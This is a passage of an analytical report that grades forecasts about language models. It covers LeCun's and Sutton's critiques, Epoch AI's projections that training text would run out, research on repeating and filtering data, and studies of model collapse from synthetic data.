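Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about physical situations like LeCun's table example about a year after the interview. GPT-4 can accept images, so LeCun could reply that it didn't learn only from text. But he was probably wrong that no text contains the information, since physics textbooks discuss friction between an object and the surface beneath it, and stories often mention trays, carts and spilled drinks. A correct answer in words does not prove that a model could push a real table without breaking anything, but LeCun had claimed that the model would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed.

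LeCun (2024) gave a broader list of weaknesses in slides for a Harvard lecture that March. He wrote that language models were good for drafting text and helping with code, but bad at reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines and calculators. He was describing the models of the time, and parts of the list soon went out of date, as METR's tool-using agents show. Around the time LeCun left Meta, he debated the Google physicist Adam Brown, who, according to The Decoder, noted that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Brown also argued that a simple objective can produce complex abilities, as evolution does, and said he saw no sign of saturation.

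LeCun now relies mostly on examples from the physical world. In January 2026 he told a Davos audience that language models had succeeded "because language is easy", and that AI still could not provide domestic robots or level-five self-driving cars, which can drive anywhere a person can (Fortune, 2026). In an earlier interview, quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he contrasted a model that passes the bar exam with a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher on the first attempt.

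LeCun's argument has changed less than his examples. In January 2022 he was already talking about teenage drivers and why video is harder to predict than text. He has since dropped the claim that a chatbot would fail a simple question about a table. The examples he kept require a machine to act, so a better chatbot can't refute them.

Robots and cars have nonetheless improved since 2022. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. Its cars are level four because they work only in areas and conditions the company has approved, so LeCun's point about level five still holds.

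Robotics also offers a direct test of whether language models help with physical tasks. For RT-2, announced in 2023, Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on robot recordings, writing each movement as a string of tokens. On tasks and settings missing from the robot recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, RT-1. RT-2 was also a far larger model, so web data may not explain the whole gain. The result still counts against LeCun's 2026 statement, quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensors. It does not show that language models could clear a table in an unfamiliar house.

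### JEPA and AMI Labs

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, the software hides part of a video, such as the next few seconds. One network, the encoder, represents the visible part as a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses that list to guess the numbers an encoder would produce for the hidden part. Training reduces the gap between the guess and the actual numbers. The system never has to draw the missing frames, so it can leave out details it can't predict.

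An encoder could satisfy this objective perfectly by giving the same numbers for every video, but the system would learn nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Meta's video models avoid it by producing the target numbers with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training does not adjust directly.

To act, the system also has to predict what its own actions will do. In LeCun's method, according to the website Stellar Moments, a model is first pretrained on about 100 years of ordinary video, then learns in a shorter stage to predict a robot's next state from its current state and an action. The robot can then plan by predicting the results of many sequences of actions, choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carrying out the first step and planning again. LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that engineers have controlled rockets this way since the 1960s, but they usually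 wrote the model of the rocket by hand, whereas he wants the machine to learn the model.

The best published evidence for JEPA is a 2025 paper from Meta, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Garrido, LeCun and colleagues showed models pairs of videos, one of which broke a physical law, for instance by having an object vanish behind a screen. They counted a model as correct if its predictions were further off for the impossible video. V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on one such test. Models that predict pixels and language models that accept video scored close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting in an abstract space teaches some physics that other methods miss, although the language models tested were from 2024.

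Later that year Assran and colleagues, also at Meta, trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings, and Meta reported that it succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. That is impressive for so little robot data, but clearing a table would take dozens of such movements in a row. Meta also acknowledged that people did notably better than the best models, including V-JEPA 2, on three new tests of physical understanding.

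LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop world models. According to French Tech Journal, he said Zuckerberg had supported the project but that Meta's AI organisation shifted its focus to catching up on language models in 2025. He also wanted to sell to power plants, drug manufacturers and other industrial customers, which are not Meta's market. The company is based in Paris, with offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's first funding round at a reported $1 billion.

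The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is weak evidence that the idea works. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun gave V-JEPA's ability to spot impossible events as his example of progress. French Tech Journal credits those models to AMI Labs, though the published versions came from Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, points out that LeCun also has a commercial reason to call language models a dead end. But he held the same view for years while working for a company that built them, so his commercial interest can't be its source.

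### Sutton on imitation and experience

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, while a world model predicts what will happen. A person who drops a glass sees whether it breaks and adjusts her expectations. A language model learns from text that glasses break, but it gets no feedback from later events on whether its answer was right.

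Sutton also denied that predicting the next token counts as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the outside world. Without a goal, he argued, no answer is better than another, and the model has no standard by which to improve. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually. This would fit the argument of his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that methods which build in human knowledge tend to lose eventually to general methods that make use of growing compute.

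Patel replied in the interview that imitation could be a starting point for reinforcement learning, and that companies had built the models that solve Olympiad problems this way. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions without observing the world. He added that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck there. Patel wrote in a later essay that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, but he agreed that the models' inability to keep learning on the job was a serious shortcoming.

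Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected to the comparison with animals. A newborn zebra can run within hours. It can't have learned this by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. In his view, pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution that gives the model a useful starting point from the only source developers have. He agreed with Sutton, though, that language models are not the simple, general learners that *The Bitter Lesson* recommends.

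Sutton's description fits pretraining much better than a finished product. When a developer trains a model on programming problems by running its code, the model learns from the consequences. But this happens during training, on tasks that software can score. After release, the model's parameters normally stay fixed, so it does not learn from its mistakes with customers in the way Sutton wants.

Sutton and LeCun both think language models are the wrong route, but they disagree about what should replace them. LeCun told the Paris audience that researchers should abandon reinforcement learning along with generative models. He argued in 2022 that a score at the end of an attempt gives a machine very little information, and that watching video gives it far more. Sutton does not accept watching video as a substitute for acting. LeCun did concede to Fridman that a machine probably has to act to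 learn what its actions cause, so the two disagree less than their slogans suggest. Since 2024 language model companies have moved towards Sutton's position by using more reinforcement learning, and they have made gains from it while keeping the pretrained model.

### Grading the claims

LeCun's forecast that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed has failed. GPT-4 could reason about such situations a year later. His remarks about dishwashers and level-five cars describe what machines can't yet do, and they remain broadly true in 2026. They can't be graded as forecasts because he set no date for when that would change.

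The shelf-life forecast falls due between January 2028 and January 2030, three to five years from January 2025. It concerns whether language models will still be the central component of AI systems, and so far events have gone against it. LeCun himself complained in January 2026 that the industry was "completely LLM-pilled", and in July that its companies were all digging the same trench. If a future system combines a language model with a world model, it may be hard to say which is central.

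LeCun's claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI is undecided. It is also becoming hard to test, since leading models now learn from images and reinforcement learning as well as text. His broader claim, that language models are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, still applies to them. He made it in a talk at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He also said that AI surpassing people would not appear within three years, that is, by September 2029.

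LeCun's argument does not imply that human-level AI is far away, though readers who find him convincing sometimes conclude that it is. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will last about as long again. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a chance of t / (t + 9) that an equally important advance arrives within t years, which is 25 per cent for three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the chance reaches 25 per cent in about five years. The rule is crude, but LeCun was at least as optimistic at Davos, where he said he expected a new paradigm within three to five years. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* reported that he told the Financial Times in 2024 that his full vision could take ten years.

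Sutton's forecast that learning from experience will overtake language models is too vague to grade. He gave no date, and he did not say whether a language model that improves through reinforcement learning would count for or against it.

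## The forecast that public text would run out

People who forecast a data wall think text works well but expect developers to run out of it, whereas LeCun and Sutton doubt that a machine can learn enough from text. Under the Chinchilla rule, every larger training run needs more text, and the stock of human-written text grows slowly. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated for Epoch AI when developers would run out, and the team revised the dates in June 2024.

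### Two dates for one forecast

In 2022 the team compared the amount of text in existence with the amount developers were using. Datasets were growing much faster than the stock of text, so if those trends continued, developers would eventually need more text than existed. This would happen soonest with high-quality text, a mix of selected web pages, books and scientific papers that the team estimated at about 10 trillion tokens. They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

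Epoch's 2022 page dates the end of high-quality text to "before 2026", while its 2024 page describes the same forecast as "by 2024". Both descriptions come from one table, which has two projections of demand. The projection that extended past growth gave a median of mid-2024 and a 90 per cent interval ending in late 2025. The one based on estimates of future compute gave a median of early 2024 and an interval ending in spring 2025. So 2024 was Epoch's middle estimate, and Epoch was almost certain that the text would run out by the end of 2025.

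Epoch called its assumptions unrealistic because they held current trends fixed and allowed no major innovations in data efficiency. In a poll, its staff gave an average probability of about 20 per cent that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They were therefore less pessimistic than readers who took the headline date as a forecast of a stall.

### How Epoch counted the web

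The 2024 revision starts with the number of web pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion of them. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplied the average amount of plain text on each, about 7,000 bytes, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, so the team simulated the full range of each and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they estimated the total from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. This gave 3,100 trillion, which they treated as an upper bound because it includes private messages and closed platforms.

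Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or duplicated text. From filtering experiments, the team judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of the deduplicated text without much loss of performance. They then raised their estimate because developers can train on the same text more than once. Experiments suggested that repetition could increase a dataset's effective size by a factor of between 3 and 15, but the team capped this at 5 because higher figures would require a very inefficient training run.

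Epoch estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. As a rough check, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is 306 trillion. The estimate therefore represents roughly 100 trillion different tokens, each used several times.

### How fast developers would use it

The team again projected demand in two ways, one of which extended the past growth of training sets. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest sets would reach 24 trillion tokens in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028.

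The other projection used compute. Putting the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter into the formula for training compute gives

tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

Villalobos and colleagues gave the two demand projections equal weight. In the combined projection, demand reaches the stock of public text in 2028 at the median, with an 80 per cent chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032.

That date assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule, but many overtrain, using far more than the rule's 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch's median moves to 2027 if developers overtrain fivefold and to 2025 if they overtrain a hundredfold.

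The date had moved from 2024 to 2028 because the estimated stock had grown thirtyfold. In 2022 Epoch assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from curated sources such as books. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, which multiplied the stock by five. Experiments also showed that models can benefit from several passes over the same text, which multiplied it by another two to five. Demand that grows 2.4-fold a year takes just under four years to grow thirtyfold, which closely matches the shift in the forecast. By the same arithmetic, if Epoch has again underestimated the stock by a factor of ten, the date would move by only about two and a half years.

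### Tokens against compute

The amount of text a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a run with 2,500 times the compute needs only 50 times the text. The table applies the formula at the Chinchilla ratio and at two higher ratios from other estimates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter | At 60 per parameter | At 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
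| 2×10^25 | 8 trillion | 14 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 4×10^26 | 37 trillion | 63 trillion | 82 trillion |
| 6×10^27 | 141 trillion | 245 trillion | 316 trillion |
| 5×10^28 | 408 trillion | 707 trillion | 913 trillion |

The first row is about the size of the original GPT-4 run, according to *What o3 Becomes by 2028*, a late 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The last row is the size of run that Epoch expected in 2028. It needs about 400 trillion tokens, which is more than the 300 trillion Epoch estimated were available in 2024 but well within the interval around that estimate. Epoch's paper also puts the stock at the crossing point at 400 trillion. The stock would grow from 300 to 400 trillion by then if the web grew by 7 or 8 per cent a year, which is within the 0 to 10 per cent Epoch assumed.

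The LessWrong post instead starts from the 240 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text that researchers had collected for a project called DataComp-LM, and guesses that at least 50 trillion are of some use. Training on those five times would give 250 trillion tokens. At 60 tokens per parameter, a ratio extrapolated from Meta's experiments for Llama 3, that is enough for a run of 6×10^27 FLOP. Fifteen passes could support a run of up to 5×10^28 FLOP, with some loss of quality.

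Epoch's figure for fivefold overtraining is also about 6×10^27 FLOP. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rely on much the same archive and the same experiments on repetition. But it shows that the ratio of tokens to parameters matters about as much as the size of the web, because going from 20 to 100 tokens per parameter cuts the compute that 300 trillion tokens can support to a fifth.

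Using up the text would not stop progress immediately, because a developer could keep enlarging the model while holding the text fixed, which Epoch calls undertraining. In the Chinchilla formula, limited model size and limited data contribute about equally to the loss when compute is divided optimally between them. An enormous model trained on fixed text could therefore remove roughly half of the loss above the formula's minimum. Epoch estimates that this gain is equivalent to up to two more tenfold increases in compute, after which progress would level off.

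### What builders said

In 2023 Amodei put the chance of stagnation at only 10 per cent, but others later said the limit had already been reached. Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". In January 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in a conversation streamed on X that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge", and that this had happened "basically last year".

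Musk did not specify a measure. His date matches Epoch's 2022 median, so he may have meant the books, papers and reference works that developers wanted first. If he meant all public text, he was wrong by a wide margin. The largest disclosed training sets of the time held under 20 trillion tokens, while Epoch estimated the usable stock at 300 trillion, counting repeated training on the same text.

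Researchers still disagree about whether data is scarce, partly because they count different things. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning web text, states that training is no longer limited by the availability of data but by poor processing. Two months later, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) called data the bottleneck. It accepts that raw text is abundant but counts only what survives strict filtering. In mathematics, code and less common languages, it notes, the amount of good text is often orders of magnitude less than a developer's compute could use.

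### The sizes developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Google did not publish dataset sizes for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so the public record probably leaves out the largest runs. Among developers that do publish them, dataset sizes grew as Epoch had projected for 2025, but the next increase has not yet appeared in published figures.

| Model | Year | Tokens in pretraining | Epoch's growth trend for that year |
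|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 15 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | about 40 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 2025 | about 22 trillion | 24 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 58 trillion |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | 2026 | 23.5 trillion | 58 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 58 trillion |

The Llama 4 figures come from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and include images and video. Meta described the whole mixture as more than 30 trillion tokens, over double the size of Llama 3's. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported more than 32 trillion in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the exact figure for the Pro model and says DeepSeek named no specific datasets. The last two rows are from the technical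 reports *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026). Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. The Motif team calculated that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers it tried.

These counts and Epoch's effective stock both include repeated text, so the comparison is fair. The largest disclosed run used about 13 per cent of the 300 trillion. A developer that started from DeepSeek's 33 trillion and increased it 2.4-fold a year would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. That is close to Epoch's median, though the disclosed figures did not grow between 2025 and 2026.

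DeepSeek's figures also show that a developer can use up a given amount of text with far less compute than the Chinchilla rule implies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it activates only 49 billion for each token. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP. Under the rule, a run of that size would use less than 6 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used almost six times as many. At its ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, a run of about 8×10^26 FLOP would use all 300 trillion tokens. A developer that needed to use less text could choose a lower ratio, but the model would be more expensive to run. *Slowdown After 2028*, a later post on the same subject as the LessWrong estimate, forecasts that natural text will run out around 2029.

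### Reading the same text again

Both estimates depend heavily on how many times developers train a model on the same text. When Epoch made its 2022 forecast, most developers trained large language models on each text once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested how much worse models become when text is repeated. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, holding compute fixed and varying how much of the text was new. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Another of the same size was trained for four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher. The two kinds of model did equally well on later tests.

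They summarised the results in a formula for how much new text a repeated dataset is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes,

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Four passes over a text count as 3.7 times the original, and sixteen passes as 10.5 times. No amount of repetition counts for more than 16 times the original. Epoch's limit of 5 is well within this range.

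Too much repetition can make a model worse, which the formula can't describe. The model starts to memorise the repeated passages and predicts new text less accurately. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise midway through some of their most repetitive runs, such as one with 44 passes, but left this out of the formula because they thought better settings could prevent it. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for the damage. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes times the number of parameters per unique token, so it grows with model size. In fuller versions of the formula, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

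They then tested the model size and number of passes over the data that each formula gives for 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The Chinchilla formula gives 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the 2023 formula gives 950 million and seven. Lovelace and colleagues' own formula gives 2.2 billion and three, and that model had the lowest loss. They also found that stronger weight decay, which discourages large parameter values during training, cut the damage by about 70 per cent.

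In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text by training a matching model on new text for each comparison. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes at the Chinchilla ratio, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Five passes would then count as about three times the original text, which supports the lower half of Epoch's range. The LessWrong post's figure of 5×10^28 FLOP relies on fifteen passes, which looks optimistic.

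How much repetition a larger model can tolerate depends on whether the amount of training text grows with it. Chai and Xiong found that when the amount of text stayed fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When they increased the text along with the model, the best number hardly changed. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives a similar theoretical result. At a data wall, models would keep growing while the text did not, so the best number of passes would fall. But these experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and nobody has published a comparison at the scale where the wall would matter.

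### Filtering, and whether to stop filtering

Better filtering lets a model learn more from each token. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced a strict filter that kept about 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion raw tokens. A model trained on the result scored 6.6 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam than the best earlier model with open data, and used 40 per cent less compute. *FLUX* (2026) extracted 50 billion usable tokens from a single snapshot of the web, where the DataComp-LM filter found 40 billion. A model trained on the FLUX text needed about a third less compute to match the score of one trained on DataComp-LM text.

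Strict filters also throw away most of the supply, and 3.8 trillion tokens is too little for a very large model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a developer with plenty of compute should filter at all. They applied five standard filters to samples of Common Crawl and trained models of increasing size on each version for as long as the results kept improving. Small models did better on filtered text, but from 330 million parameters upwards, unfiltered text eventually gave better results. Large models even gained from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

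If this holds at full scale, the text that filters now discard is a reserve many times larger than the text developers use. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would become the better choice only from about 10^30 FLOP, 20 times the compute of the run that Epoch associates with the end of usable text in 2028. Between those two amounts of compute, a developer would do better with some filtering, and Epoch's smaller estimate of the stock would still apply.

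### Private, licensed and non-text data

Epoch also looked beyond public text. Converted to tokens, the web's images come to about 300 trillion and its video to about 1,350 trillion, which Epoch judged too little to prevent a bottleneck. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens of text. Adding that text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but Epoch thought large-scale use unlikely because it would violate users' privacy and rival companies hold the data.

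Meta has since trained Llama 4 on public and licensed data, public Instagram and Facebook posts, and people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. It left out posts shared with a limited audience. Developers that don't own a social network can't easily do the same.

Developers can also add related kinds of text to the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language. Paying people to write is less promising. Epoch calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Having a model rewrite human text is far cheaper, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is a recent attempt to do this.

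### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026, Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, and Han published a test on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. It measured how much improvements in data have contributed to pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The 2019 pair was GPT-2's design and a collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 pair was the recipe for OLMo-2, an open model, and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered scrape of the web.

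They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination, they looked for the best split between model size and training tokens, then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. They measured each improvement by how much less compute the newer version needed to reach the same score. At the largest budget, six years of better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51 a year, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24 a year.

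The compute savings from the newer recipe and the newer text overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but the 2025 recipe and text improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Patel and Han report that the two gains are mostly independent, which is true of the test scores but not of the compute savings.

Their largest training run was also about two million times smaller than the original GPT-4 run. They point out that small models have little capacity to spare, so careful data selection probably helps them more than large ones. This fits what Mohri and colleagues found. Many advances in model design are meant to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that a small test doesn't measure. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore probably overstates the share that data contributes at the frontier. Still, Epoch AI similarly suggests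 in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

Better data selection has postponed the data wall, because a developer who needs 12 times less compute also needs about 3.5 times fewer tokens under the Chinchilla rule. But most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same Common Crawl archive, and Patel and Han warn that developers can improve a fixed archive only so far. They expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall if synthetic data does not extend the archive. They see no particular reason to think such a stall will happen, though, and say that reinforcement learning has supplied many of the recent gains anyway.

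### What has come true so far

Epoch's 2022 forecast was partly right. Developers did reach datasets of 10 trillion tokens in 2024, as it projected, and Llama 3's dataset exceeded that figure. But good text did not run out at 10 trillion tokens, because of innovations the forecast had assumed would not happen. This report does not grade the 20 per cent chance of a slowdown by 2040 given by Epoch's staff, or Amodei's 10 per cent.

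The 2024 forecast can't be judged yet, because its interval runs from 2026 to 2032 and the largest disclosed training run still used far less text than the public stock. Epoch never forecast that models would stop improving once training sets matched that stock, and it said in 2024 that it expected developers to find a way past the limit. The LessWrong estimate that text would not seriously interfere with scaling before 6×10^27 FLOP can't be judged yet either, because no developer has disclosed a run that large.

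## The warning that training on machine-written text would degrade models

Synthetic data is the obvious substitute for developers who run short of human-written text. But in May 2023, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *The Curse of Recursion* that models trained on the output of earlier models would lose rare cases first and then degrade altogether. They first called this "model dementia" and later renamed it "model collapse". If this held in general, training on synthetic data would harm models, and developers might not be able to avoid it, because machine-written text was spreading across the web pages they collected.

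The revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature* and reached a much wider audience. The preprint's summary had attributed irreversible defects to the use of model-generated content, while the *Nature* summary attributed them more narrowly to its "indiscriminate use".

### How rare cases disappear

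Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates a new dataset of a million tokens. The word will appear once on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it does not appear at all. If it doesn't, a model trained only on the new dataset cannot produce the word, and neither can later models trained on its output. Common words survive because they appear thousands of times.

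Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. Shumailov told Gizmodo that at this stage models lose "performance on minority data". In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied. The errors get worse if the network is too simple to represent the data or if training does not find the best fit.

The bell curve, or normal distribution, gives the simplest worked case. Draw 100 samples from a curve with a variance of 1, estimate the mean and variance, draw 100 new samples from the estimated curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean always sits in the middle of its sample, so the distances come out slightly too small, on average by a factor of 99/100. After k generations,

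expected variance = 0.99^k

which is 90 per cent of the original after 10 generations and 37 per cent after 100.

Statisticians remove this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, as Shumailov and colleagues did. The average variance over many runs then stays at 1, but only because large increases in a few runs offset decreases in the rest. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36 per cent of its starting value after 100 generations. The mean also drifts, because each generation starts from the last one's slightly wrong estimate.

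Larger samples slow all of this down. With 10,000 samples a generation, the expected variance shrinks by only 0.01 per cent per generation, and the fall to 37 per cent takes 10,000 generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also found that a word's chance of surviving k generations is at least 1 − e^(−m/k), where m is the number of times it occurred in the original text. Over 10 generations, a word that occurred 100 times is almost certain to survive, while a word that occurred once is guaranteed only about a 10 per cent chance. These results assume that each model is close to the best statistical fit, which real networks may not be.

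### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations, repeating the experiment five times.

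The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. OPT-125m scored 115 on wikitext2 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real text. When later generations saw no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. When each generation also saw a random 10 per cent of the original text, the damage was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers suspected that repetition might explain the decline, so they penalised repeated phrases. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original model.

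Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text better than OPT-125m did before the extra training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Position* that perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's level. Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the decline, because beam search looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording that random sampling would sometimes keep.

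Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any rise in error as collapse and others count only a rise without limit, so two teams have drawn opposite conclusions from the same chart.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing human data

The experiment discarded most or all of the human text at each generation, whereas developers normally keep their old data and add to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices in a linear model, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of its inputs. The model fits its weights to noisy observations, then produces new outputs with fresh noise, and the next generation learns from those. The table gives the squared error relative to the first model's.

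| Generation | Each new batch replaces the old data | Each new batch joins the old data | Growing dataset, all from the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 5.19 |

When each batch replaces the old data, every generation inherits the errors of the one before and adds a full unit of its own, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the batch that arrives at generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, and its noise shifts the fitted weights only 1/i as much. The squared error it adds is therefore 1/i² of a unit. Successive generations add 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

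In the last column, the dataset grows at the same rate but the latest model has written all of it. The amounts there shrink only as 1/i, so their sum grows slowly without limit. Keeping the real data therefore matters, and without it a growing dataset is not enough unless it grows faster. In Shumailov and colleagues' formula for the bell curve, each generation adds an error of roughly 1/M, where M is its number of samples. Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year in Epoch's data. If M grew that fast with each generation, the total error would stay below 1.72 times the first error even with no real data left. This counts only sampling error, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, a 2025 theory paper, finds that a learner with a systematic bias needs its samples to grow faster than an unbiased one does.

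Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they replaced the previous stories with each model's output, loss rose with every generation, and by the eighth a model was inventing words such as "possibilitant". When they added the new stories to the old ones, loss stayed level or fell. These results held for every model and setting they tried, but because the original stories were also machine-written, the experiment is weak evidence about the variety of human writing. Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared, as they would in early collapse.

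### A small share can still do harm

Error can stay bounded without the model improving. In the linear model, adding 99 synthetic batches to one real batch leaves the error 63 per cent higher than with the real batch alone, whereas 100 real batches would cut the error to about a hundredth of that from one.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made this objection precise. They mixed real and synthetic data in a linear model and found that, with plenty of data,

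error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

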